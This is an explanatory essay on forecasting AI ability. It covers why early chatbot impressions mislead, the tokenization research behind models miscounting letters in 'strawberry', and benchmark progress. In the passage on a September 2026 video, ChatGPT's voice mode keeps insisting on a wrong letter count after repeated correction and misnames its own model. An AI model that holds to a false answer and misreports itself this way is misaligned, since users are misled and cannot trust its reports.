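# Predicting what AI will be able to do, and why early experience with it misleads

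## What people are judging when they judge AI

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, and by when. A few specialists do it with data on past progress. Most people do it informally, whenever they wonder whether a job is safe or a skill is still worth learning, and they usually judge from chatbots. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, asked which technology first comes to mind at the mention of AI. About three in ten people named chatbots or a chatbot brand, more than named anything else. About half of the adults did not use chatbots, so much of the public can rely only on other people's reports.

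A chatbot's answer is evidence about one program on one day. How much we can learn from it about AI in general depends on which program gave it and how that program compares with others.

### The basic terms

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and carry out tasks. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains the training with an unfinished sentence: a professor gave a student a lower grade than he... The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next word ("deserved", say) more likely and a wrong one, such as "grapes", less likely. In practice, models predict tokens, chunks of text that are often parts of words, which is why early models miscounted letters.

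Developers turn a model that predicts text into a chatbot by training it further on conversations and on the choices of human workers who pick the best of several answers. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a product built around such a model. OpenAI has replaced the model many times but kept the name, so two people who have "tried ChatGPT" may have used very different models.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4o was a frontier model in the summer of 2024 but no longer is. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and takes many steps to finish a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, has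 more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems.

People always use a model through other software, which engineers call a harness. The harness determines how long the model can work, what it can look up and what it retains from earlier steps, and it can change the result a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from step to step.

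### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The ChatGPT of late 2022 answered within seconds from its training alone and did nothing further. One change since then is that developers have trained larger models on more text because, as The Yale Review notes, performance in generating language generally improves dramatically as both grow. GPT-3, the forerunner of the first ChatGPT model, had about 175 billion parameters. OpenAI has not revealed the sizes of its more recent models, which are probably much larger.

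Developers also added a kind of training that doesn't need human raters, who can reward only answers that look good to them. It works where a computer can check the result, as with a sum that has a known answer or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, a program checks each one, and the training makes the steps that led to correct results more likely. This is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it among the main investments behind that model. It probably helps explain why AI has improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, observe that a computer can verify mathematical answers rigorously, while many other fields need expensive tests or subjective judgment.

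Trial and error of this kind also made models better at reasoning in writing. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that at an early stage, in December 2024, most models still miscounted the r's in "strawberry", while the reasoning model o1-preview counted them correctly but took around 22 seconds. The effect was larger in competition mathematics. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives Grok 4 a composite score of 88% in 2025. A year earlier, language models could solve only the easiest of those problems.

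AI systems later gained tools and more time to work, but a person who types one question into a chat window and reads the reply sees little of this. When Epoch AI tests a model on its hardest mathematics benchmark, the model can write and run code and use up to a million tokens per problem (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of work on a computer desktop, at roughly 40 minutes per task. In long programming sessions, the same model can keep notes and search its own earlier work. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a test on research mathematics, gave each system 24 hours and no human help.

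### A dated comparison

*Why AI can't spell 'strawberry'* (TechCrunch, August 2024) reported that GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both counted two r's in the word. There are three, and the mistake became a viral meme. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) describes a broader test, with 500 randomly chosen words, in which every model studied struggled to count letters. The models were about as accurate on this task as on a broad benchmark of academic knowledge, or less accurate.

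That November, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems written with more than 60 mathematicians. None of the six models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of them. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, which has 50 harder problems. For most of these, professors or postdoctoral researchers condensed a few weeks of research into one question with a checkable answer. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, puts it at 6.3%, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. Most leading models scored zero. Epoch AI wrote at the time that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

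The FrontierMath Tier 4 problems lasted fourteen months before AI had solved all of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a score of 19% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

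There are two reasons to be cautious about this series. First, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. A correct answer to a faulty problem can be marked wrong, so the 2025 scores may have been too low. The correction cannot explain much of the rise, however. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been unanswerable in 2025, three correct answers would have been only about 10% of the remaining 29. Second, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems. Yet GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the problems OpenAI had not seen (55%) than on those it had (25%). With so few problems, that gap may be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the model had simply learned the answers.

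On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For large enough *s*, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + ..., and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The hypothesis states that every zero of the function, apart from the known ones at the negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly one half. The position of the zeros determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the frequency of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community certified the proof the day after its release, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several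 independent programs had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean community blog, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check on university servers also finished without errors.

The proof came twenty-seven months after the strawberry article. The results in between come from different models on different tasks, and an expert worked alongside the model in the last case, so they do not form a single scale. But they show how quickly a correct observation about AI can go out of date.

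### Three inferences from experience to forecast

Somebody who tries a chatbot and comes away with a view about the future of AI has made three inferences, usually without separating them:

1. from the answers seen to the ability of the system that gave them;
2. from that system to the best systems of the same date;
3. from the best systems of today to those of later years.

Any of the three can fail while the other two hold, which can make the estimate too low or too high. In an invented but ordinary case, a bookkeeper named Ruth opens a free chatbot in August 2024 because her nephew has sent her the joke about AI miscounting the r's in "strawberry". She asks it how many there are, reads "two" and closes the window. By dinner she has decided that AI cannot count and will never do accounts.

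**From answers to the system.** Ruth has learned only that one program got one question wrong. A commenter on Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) noticed that same week that "raspberry" and "loganberry" came out right, so Ruth might have formed a different opinion if she had asked about a different berry. She could also have asked the program to list the letters first and then count the r's in its list. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* reports that the ChatGPT models of 2024 gave the correct answer when asked this way. Results can also vary when the same question is repeated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the same 48 problems. The model solved six problems in each run, but not the same six, for a total of eight different problems.

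Ruth could as easily have overestimated the program. If she had asked for a polite reminder to a client who pays late, she would probably have received a good one, and might then have trusted the program with a tax return. Or she might have repeated the strawberry question in November 2025, read "three" and concluded that the fault had been fixed. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) documents that the leading models of that month answered the famous question correctly but still failed on slight variations, such as a misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. Experts can make the same mistake with harder tasks. Someone who saw Astra's 97.6% might suppose that it could solve most open problems in mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems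 68 unsolved problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, and the others solved none.

**From the system to the frontier.** Even if Ruth had tested her chatbot thoroughly and judged it fairly, she would have known little about the best systems, because systems available in the same week can differ greatly in ability. The organizers of First Proof gave five systems the same ten research problems in October 2026. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and Astra by itself solved seven. The system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none, and the reviewers found it generally less capable than the leading model of the previous December. Ruth's free account would not have shown her what Astra could do, because OpenAI announced it for paying subscribers.

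Overestimates often come from treating "the best AI" as one thing. If Ruth's son writes software with Claude Fable 5.1 and hears that GPT-6 Astra ranks first overall, he may expect Astra to write better software too. In September 2026, Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's general index, by 166 points to 164. But Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that it trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Ruth may make the reverse inference, from one specific ability to AI in general, if she reads about the Riemann hypothesis and credits the assistant in her accounting package with the same powers.

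**From the frontier to the future.** Even someone who knows exactly what today's best system can do doesn't know how long it will stay the best. In July 2025 AI could solve almost nothing in Tier 4, and anyone who took this for a lasting limit was wrong within fourteen months. In August 2026 Anthropic published a new mathematical result that Claude had produced as a byproduct of a failed attempt to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof of the hypothesis came only three months later.

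People can just as easily expect too much. In 2024 it was reasonable to predict that a fault as trivial as miscounting letters would vanish within a year, but the variations of November 2025 would have proved that prediction wrong. Williams raises a larger doubt, that the kind of intelligence the proof required may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that models that solve the hardest problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. Even within mathematics, AI shows signs of being uneven. The First Proof reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and judged the writing of AI systems generally weak. If Ruth reads the November headlines and expects AI to run her office by spring, she is extending a trend in checkable problems to a job full of phone calls and missing receipts, where the proof is poor evidence of what AI can do.

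Ruth's judgment in 2024 combined three underestimates, and no single remedy would have corrected them all. She could have learned more about her own chatbot by asking it more questions and wording them differently, and about the frontier by spending an hour with o1-preview once it was available. To learn how fast the frontier was moving, she would have needed results on comparable tasks from several different dates.

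## Why early language models miscounted letters

The chatbot that answered Ruth never received the letters of "strawberry". Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with an identification number. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, a blog post about the viral mistake, reports that for GPT-4 the tokens are "str", "aw" and "berry", numbered 496, 675 and 15717. The model calculates with these numbers, and it can't tell from 15717 alone that "berry" contains two r's. To answer correctly, it must have learned during training how many r's each token contains, and it must then add 1, 0 and 2 to get 3.

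Published accounts of this example differ on how the word is split. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the pieces as "str", "raw" and "berry" for GPT-4o, which came after GPT-4 and has a different tokenizer. Those pieces would spell "strrawberry", with four r's, so "str" is probably a misprint. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the other paper, gives "st", "raw" and "berry" for the same tokenizer. These pieces spell the word correctly, and the sum of their r's is 0 + 1 + 2.

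Even that sum applies only when the word stands alone. In the question "How many R's are in strawberry?" a space comes before the word, and GPT-4o's tokenizer turns the space and the word into a single token, number 101830, according to *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The model then has no separate counts to add, so it must have learned enough about token 101830 to get the answer. Capitals and punctuation also change the tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* lists sixteen ways "strawberry" can appear in GPT-4's input, which together use 22 different tokens, and the model has to connect all of them with one spelling.

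### How a tokenizer chooses the pieces

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which Sato and Sasano (2026) describe in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* The procedure starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, and merges that pair into a new piece. It then repeats the search, treating merged pieces as units. The result is an ordered list of merge rules, which the tokenizer applies to new text from the top down. The order of the rules can change how text is split. For example, "abcd" can become "a" and "bcd" if the rule that joins b and c comes before the rule that joins c and d, or "ab" and "cd" if the two rules are swapped.

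Where a word is cut therefore depends on frequency, and the cuts need not match syllables or meaningful parts of words. GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps "measurement" whole but cuts "organizing" into "organ" and "izing". Developers accept this because it saves computation. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each prediction takes a lot of computation. Conde and colleagues give the example of a short reply that takes GPT-4o six predictions and would take 25 letter by letter. At the other extreme, a separate token for every word in every language would make the list of possible next tokens enormous. GPT-4o's list has about 200,000 entries.

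### How a model learns spelling it never receives

Even fairly old models can nevertheless spell words such as "strawberry" letter by letter when asked, so they must have learned the letters from their training text. Some of the evidence there is direct, such as spelling lists. Commenters on *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* point out that misspellings, words in capitals and program code that splits strings also give indirect evidence of what a token contains.

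Sato and Sasano looked for subtler hints. They trained small language models and then took each token's embedding, the list of numbers the model learns for that token. A second program, called a probe, had to determine from the embedding alone whether the token contained a given letter. Half of the test tokens did, so guessing would score 50%. The probe scored 66.7% on their main model and 84.0% on GPT-J, a larger public model.

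They then tested which clues in the training text mattered by removing them. In one experiment they replaced every letter with a random one, which destroyed all spelling patterns and meaning. The probe still scored 58.2% when the model used byte-pair encoding, but exactly 50.0% when each whole word was a token. Byte-pair encoding leaves clues because letter pairs that its merge rules seldom join tend to be split between neighbouring tokens, so a token's neighbours provide information about its letters. Spelling conventions also help by limiting what can follow a given piece. English, for example, puts "tch" after short vowels. When Sato and Sasano cut words mechanically into three-letter pieces, the probe scored 80.3% on pieces from inside a word and 50.1% on pieces that began one, where no earlier piece narrowed the options. Meaning and grammar contributed less. Words such as "slip", "slide"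 and "slope" share letters and a sense, and endings such as "-ed" share letters and a function. Removing either kind of clue lowered the score by three or four percentage points.

So a model pieces together its knowledge of spelling by inference, and how complete that knowledge is depends on the amount of training. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) studied how it develops. They argue that ordinary text contains little information about spelling because readers can see the letters and writers have no reason to mention them. To isolate the effect, they invented vocabularies of random strings, each four, six or eight letters long and each a single token. They then trained small models on 19 tasks using sentences made of sixteen such strings. Seven tasks involved whole words, such as reversing their order, and twelve involved characters, such as deleting a chosen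 letter or writing each word backwards. None involved counting, so the study measures only the knowledge of letters that counting requires.

The models learned the whole-word tasks easily. On the character tasks, their accuracy stayed close to zero for most of training and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer. With 8,192 tokens of four letters, a model with 10 million parameters still had not shown the rise after 750,000 training steps. A model with 45 million parameters showed it at 180,000 steps, and one with 150 million at 81,000. When Cosma and colleagues added a small module that supplied the letters of each token, the smallest model showed it at 77,000 steps.

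Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden rise with percolation, an idea from network theory. In the network they describe, lines connect each token to the letters it contains. Training adds the lines gradually, and for a long time they form separate clusters. Past a certain density, the clusters join into one connected network, and the model begins to generalize. The theory predicts that the training needed to reach this point grows with √(*V* × *K*), where *V* is the number of tokens and *K* the number of letters in each. A vocabulary four times as large should therefore need twice as much training. When the researchers rescaled their training curves by this quantity, the rises for different vocabularies lined up.

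It is unclear how sudden the change was. The study counted an answer as correct only if every character matched, so a model that improved steadily but still made one mistake per sentence would score zero throughout. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring affects the curves, though they cite earlier work in which more lenient measures start to rise at the same point. Sato and Sasano, whose probe tested one letter at a time, found steady growth from early in training, from 61.4% to 66.7%. Both results can be true, because partial knowledge can build up smoothly while a model still fails a task that needs all of it. A forecaster who relies on a single test therefore can't tell whether a model that scores zero is far from the skill or just short of it.

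### Are tokens the whole cause?

The popular explanation of the strawberry mistake is that tokens hide the letters. Some researchers also blame tokenization. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) calls it a key factor in such failures, and *StringLLM* (2024) traces models' poor understanding of strings to it. But if hidden letters were the only cause, errors should depend heavily on how the tokenizer splits a word, and a model that receives the letters should count them correctly.

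Uzan and Pinter (2026) ran the largest test of the first prediction in *CHARBENCH*. They drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a public collection of text and asked seven non-reasoning models four kinds of question about them: how often a given letter occurs, how many different letters there are, where a given letter first occurs, and where it last occurs. The models did best at counting a given letter, as in the strawberry question, with an average accuracy of 77.3%, and GPT-4o reached 89.5%. They did worst at finding a letter's last occurrence, with an average accuracy of 32.4%.

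Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with properties of each word. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) In letter counting, the number of tokens hardly mattered, with an average correlation of −0.05. Word length mattered more, at −0.21, and the true count mattered most, at −0.31. For GPT-4o the true count stood out even more, at −0.34, compared with −0.10 for length and 0.01 for the number of tokens. A word that contains the letter three times is therefore hard however it is split into tokens. On questions about a letter's position, however, GPT-4o did worse when the letter was in a longer token, with correlations of about −0.25, as we would expect if a long token hides the order of its letters.

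Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, spread evenly over different lengths, and it got 1,188 wrong. They then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on the correct counts for another 7,790 words. They also trained versions on the letters "a" and "m", and tested every version on all three letters.

| Version of GPT-4o | Errors counting "r" | Errors counting "a" | Errors counting "m" |
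|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on "r" | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on "a" | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on "m" | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

The tokenizer was the same in every row, so tokens make letters hard but not impossible to count. It is less clear what the model learned from the extra training. Its counting of m's improved greatly, which suggests that it did more than memorize the number of r's in each token. But its counting of a's barely changed, so it doesn't seem to have learned to count letters in general.

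Fu and colleagues tested eight models on 10,000 words and sorted the errors by word length, repeated letters and token boundaries, which Conde and colleagues did not do. They asked for the count of every letter in a word, and their instructions included "strawberry", correctly counted, as a worked example. The best model, GPT-4o, made a mistake in 17% of the words. Errors had little to do with how common a word was. They correlated most strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model) and less strongly with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). The models seldom reported letters that were absent, but when a letter occurred two or three times they mostly counted too few. Error rates were similar for letters that occur twice within one token and letters that occur once in each of two tokens, so Fu and colleagues concluded that tokenization is not the main problem.

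The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows only that a token boundary between two r's adds no difficulty. The model receives no individual letters in either case, so the two r's of "berry" are as hidden in one token as they would be in two. The number of tokens in a word is also a poor measure of how much of its spelling is hidden from the model.

The second prediction, that visible letters should solve the problem, can be tested more directly. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma forced the tokenizer to split each word into single characters, and the models did no better and sometimes did worse. Uzan and Pinter object that this gives a model input unlike anything in its training. The objection has some force, but Xu and Ma also gave models whole film reviews in single characters, and the models usually still judged correctly whether the reviewer liked the film, so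 they could evidently use text in this form. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* avoids the objection because its models had information about the letters in each token from the start of training. Counting accuracy in a small model rose from 12.6% to 27.4%. Hidden letters must therefore explain part of the failure, but something else must explain much of the rest.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) had models with 2 to 9 billion parameters complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than chance. Yet a probe could read the correct count from the models' internal numbers more than 80% of the time at most stages of the calculation. In the last stages, the models shifted probability from the correct answer to a habitual one. Several answered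 "1" to nearly everything. That fits the undercounting that Fu and colleagues found, since most letters in most words occur only once.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tested counting without hidden letters. He asked five small models how often the word "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples, where each apple was one token. Two models answered correctly. The other three answered 8, 14 and 8, and each gave the same wrong number every time, although a probe could again recover the correct count almost perfectly. Putting commas between the words corrected two of the three. When he replaced one apple with a banana and left out the commas, all five failed, which tokenization can't explain. However, the largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the two that counted the apples correctly were among the larger ones, so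 the result may not extend to frontier models.

Overall, the evidence supports two explanations. Models process text as tokens, without direct access to letters, and this hurts most in questions about position. A model can also miscount when it has the information it needs, if it tries to give the count in a single step.

### Three remedies

All three remedies that people found for the strawberry mistake replace that single step with several.

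The simplest workaround is to have the model spell the word first. Tokenizers generally include a token for each single letter, so when a model writes "s t r a w b e r r y" with spaces, each letter becomes a separate token that the model can use as it continues. Writing out a running count also helps. The model computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence, and each written token adds another pass. A commenter on *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* told GPT-3.5, one of the early ChatGPT models, to put one letter on each line and keep a tally of the r's. The model slightly misplaced the tally, marking the first r next to the "a", but reached a total of three.

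Spelling out a word is not always enough for a model to count its letters correctly, because keeping a running tally matters as much as the spelling. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) describes a model that wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly, reported finding one r, and concluded that there were two. It had written the letters but had not gone through them one by one.

In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, GPT-4o counted letters correctly in 82.4% of words when it answered directly. When prompted to reason first, it answered all four kinds of question in the study perfectly, including word length and the number of distinct letters. Models trained to reason go letter by letter without being prompted, probably because attempts that did so were correct more often during their trial-and-error training. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was apparently known inside the company as "strawberry" before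 its release, according to Conde and colleagues.

The third remedy is to have the model write a program that counts the letters. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* describes asking ChatGPT to write and run a program in the language Python, which gave the answer three. In a few lines, the program stored the word, converted it to lower case and counted the letter "r". Python treats a word as a sequence of characters, so tokens don't affect the count. The model only has to copy the word and write a very common command. Xu and Ma found the same with models specialized in programming, which miscounted when they answered directly but wrote programs that counted perfectly.

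Using code works only if the model can write the right program. *StringLLM* tested three small models on string problems that they had to solve by writing code. On random strings, they succeeded between 14% and 22% of the time before fine-tuning and between 67% and 74% after it. Using code also works only if somebody or something prompts the model to do it. ChatGPT could already run Python in 2024, but few users knew that, and people who asked the question without mentioning code got a wrong answer.

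### What the mistake was evidence of

The strawberry mistake was good evidence about how text enters a language model. Someone who understood it could have predicted other failures, such as trouble finding a letter's position or writing an unusual word backwards. Arithmetic is the most useful example. GPT-3's tokenizer encoded "2020" as a single token, 41655, but split "2021" into "20" and "21", so the model could not add digit by digit as people do. "LLMs can't see pixels or characters" reports that developers have since fixed this by splitting all numbers into groups of a set length, which has made modern models "pretty good at math". For Ruth's question about accounts, it would have been worth investigating how the model handled digits, which its miscount of the r's in "strawberry" could not show.

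Miscounting letters was poor evidence of how well a model could write proofs or programs. If counting letters drew on the same ability as mathematics, extra training in mathematics should improve it. Xu and Ma compared models specialized in mathematics and programming with the general models they were built from, and the specialized models counted no better, even though they had improved in their own fields. This makes sense, because a proof rarely depends on the spelling of its words, and a model can write a program with tokens that stand for whole commands and names.

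The case that miscounted letters reveal a wider weakness is stronger than the jokes of 2024 suggested. Datta and colleagues argue that if models cannot perform such elementary operations reliably, their success at harder tasks may rest on unstable foundations. Their results and Venkatesh's show models giving wrong answers when the right ones were recoverable from their internal calculations. This fault is more general than a lack of information about letters and could occur on any subject. The viral exchange also supports this view. ChatGPT counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", gave the sum as three, and then repeated that "strawberry" had only two. When the user asked whether it was sure, it said yes. It did not warn the user that the question called for spelling out the word or using code. The errors continued after the variations of late 2025, with a miscounted "seventeen" in September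 2026.

These points are reason to distrust a quick, confident answer, even from a model that has just solved something difficult, but not to predict what models will never be able to do. The studies that found correct counts overridden by wrong ones used models with at most 9 billion parameters and looked at answers given without written steps. When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, its errors on the same kind of question disappeared.

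## What an easy mistake made today does and does not show

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a conversation with ChatGPT's voice mode that a content creator known as Husk posted as a video on September 13, 2026. Husk asked how many e's there are in "seventeen", and the app answered three. The correct answer is four. The app then spelled the word aloud correctly but still counted three e's. Husk objected several times and pointed out that the app had by then spelled out all four e's about five times. When asked at the end whether it agreed, the app answered that it was still three.

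The app had also named GPT-6 as its underlying model and called it "pretty much" the smartest one available, so viewers had some reason to think that one of the best systems of 2026 was failing at a task for a seven-year-old. An OpenAI employee replied that this was a misunderstanding. The voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so here. The app's statement was weak evidence in any case, because a language model can't inspect the system it is part of and can name itself only from its training or from instructions the developer supplies.

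So the video showed almost nothing about whether GPT-6 can count letters. It was much better evidence about the voice mode, which gave a wrong answer, misnamed its model and did not pass the question on even when the user objected. Husk asked the employee why an objection would not trigger a second check, and the employee called this a "good point". Landymore argues that the explanation may excuse GPT-6 but not the company, since few users can know that their questions sometimes go to a weaker model.

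### What decides which system answers

Which system a person gets when using ChatGPT depends on at least five things: the date, the price of the account, whether they use voice or text, the effort setting and the tools.

The date matters even over a few weeks. GPT-Live-1 was "older" than GPT-6, but it had arrived in ChatGPT only in July 2026, and OpenAI offered it to outside developers three days before Husk's video. OpenAI soon followed it with GPT-Live-1.1, which opened to developers on November 19, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's report *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). Price matters too. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Live, A New Model That Brings Human-Like Voice Conversations* mentions separate versions of the July voice model for free and paying users.

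People expect a voice model to reply within the normal pause of a conversation, which leaves little time for the written steps that fixed most letter-counting errors in text models. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes the company's answer to this problem, a model that listens and speaks at the same time and can delegate "deeper reasoning and actions" to other models and tools. This works well only if the model delegates the questions that need it. "How many e's are in seventeen?" sounds easy, which may be why the fast model answered it without delegating.

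The effort setting determines how much a model reasons before it answers. Users can often choose it in text chats, but many never change it. As for tools, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, as described earlier. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the same benchmark, but only with a special adapter from the provider.

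### Karpathy's two groups

Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team and a former director of AI at Tesla, argued in April 2026 that differences of this kind were splitting public opinion. Many people, he wrote, had tried the free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and let it shape their views too much. They laughed at the models' quirks and shared videos of an earlier voice mode fumbling the question of whether to walk or drive to the car wash. A second group paid for the best agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They watched agents finish work they would have expected to take days or weeks, and they took the agents' abilities and pace of improvement far more seriously. Karpathy thought both groups were describing something real and so were talking past each other.

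Karpathy also argued that recent progress has been steepest in technical work and much less dramatic in search, writing and advice, which would be true even if everyone had a paid account. He said this is because trial-and-error training suits code much better than prose, and because technical work is worth more to business customers, so the companies assign more of their staff to it. If he is right, Ruth could pay $200 a month, ask for the same polite reminder to a late client, and notice little improvement. She would be right about reminders, but she couldn't tell from them how much AI had improved at programming.

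Karpathy was describing his own social media feed, and he did not count how many people formed their views this way. The Pew survey found that about half of US adults did not use chatbots at all in early 2026, so a bad free version can't have disappointed them directly, though they may have seen the clips. Karpathy also belongs to the second group himself, and he half acknowledged the resulting bias when he joked that this group suffers the most from "AI Psychosis". People who see AI at its strongest every day can easily assume that it is equally strong elsewhere.

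### Judging AI by its best demonstrations

That assumption is an example of a more general error, treating the most impressive thing an AI has done as typical of what it does. Developers publish their strongest results. The Yale Review notes that companies usually announce a new system with benchmarks on which it beats its competitors, and quotes the claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT is "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world". Journalists look for what is new, and users share the answers that astonished them but rarely the ordinary ones.

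Two measures make the difference precise. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model gets right at least once in *k* tries. *Pass^k* is the share that it gets right in all *k* tries. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and each try is independent of the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

The chance of succeeding at least once and the chance of succeeding every time are equal for a single try, but they diverge as the number of tries grows. A system that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty tries, which is enough for a demonstration. Its chance of succeeding four times in a row is one in ten thousand.

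Which of the two measures matters depends on how easily someone can recognize a right answer. In mathematics, a single success can be enough. Claude's earlier failure on the Riemann hypothesis did not weaken the proof, because a computer could check every line. But if Ruth has to redo the sums to find out which of the four tax returns is correct, the system has saved her no work.

AI failures, like AI successes, go viral when they are striking. Few people would have watched a video of ChatGPT correctly counting the e's in "seventeen". If a model makes a certain mistake once in a thousand conversations and a million people have that conversation, about a thousand of them will see the mistake, and one is enough for a clip. We can't estimate how often a system succeeds at a task from a viral clip, which proves only that the system can do the task or that it sometimes fails.

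### How often the best models fail at easy questions

Measuring how often models make easy mistakes requires giving many models the same easy questions many times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, did this with 18 models and 544 short prompts, some with pictures. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many in the front have no steam rising from them (four). Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models had no web search and could not run code, so the results show how they perform without these tools.

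The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but not the logic. Such changes can affect a model's answer, as with the misspelled "strawberry" of 2025. In another example, from Apple research described in The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but adding irrelevant details like this made several models do dramatically worse.

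How Kelly and colleagues chose the questions affects what the scores mean. They started with widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed models making elementary errors, and used these to decide which basic skills to test. They then wrote new questions and ran each one four times on five models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. The question also had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and failing it had to look absurd for such a capable system, a criterion they call "Shock Value". The exam is therefore a collection of known weak spots, and a model's error rate on it is probably higher than on easy questions in general.

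People found the questions easy. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, so they made mistakes less often than the raters did.

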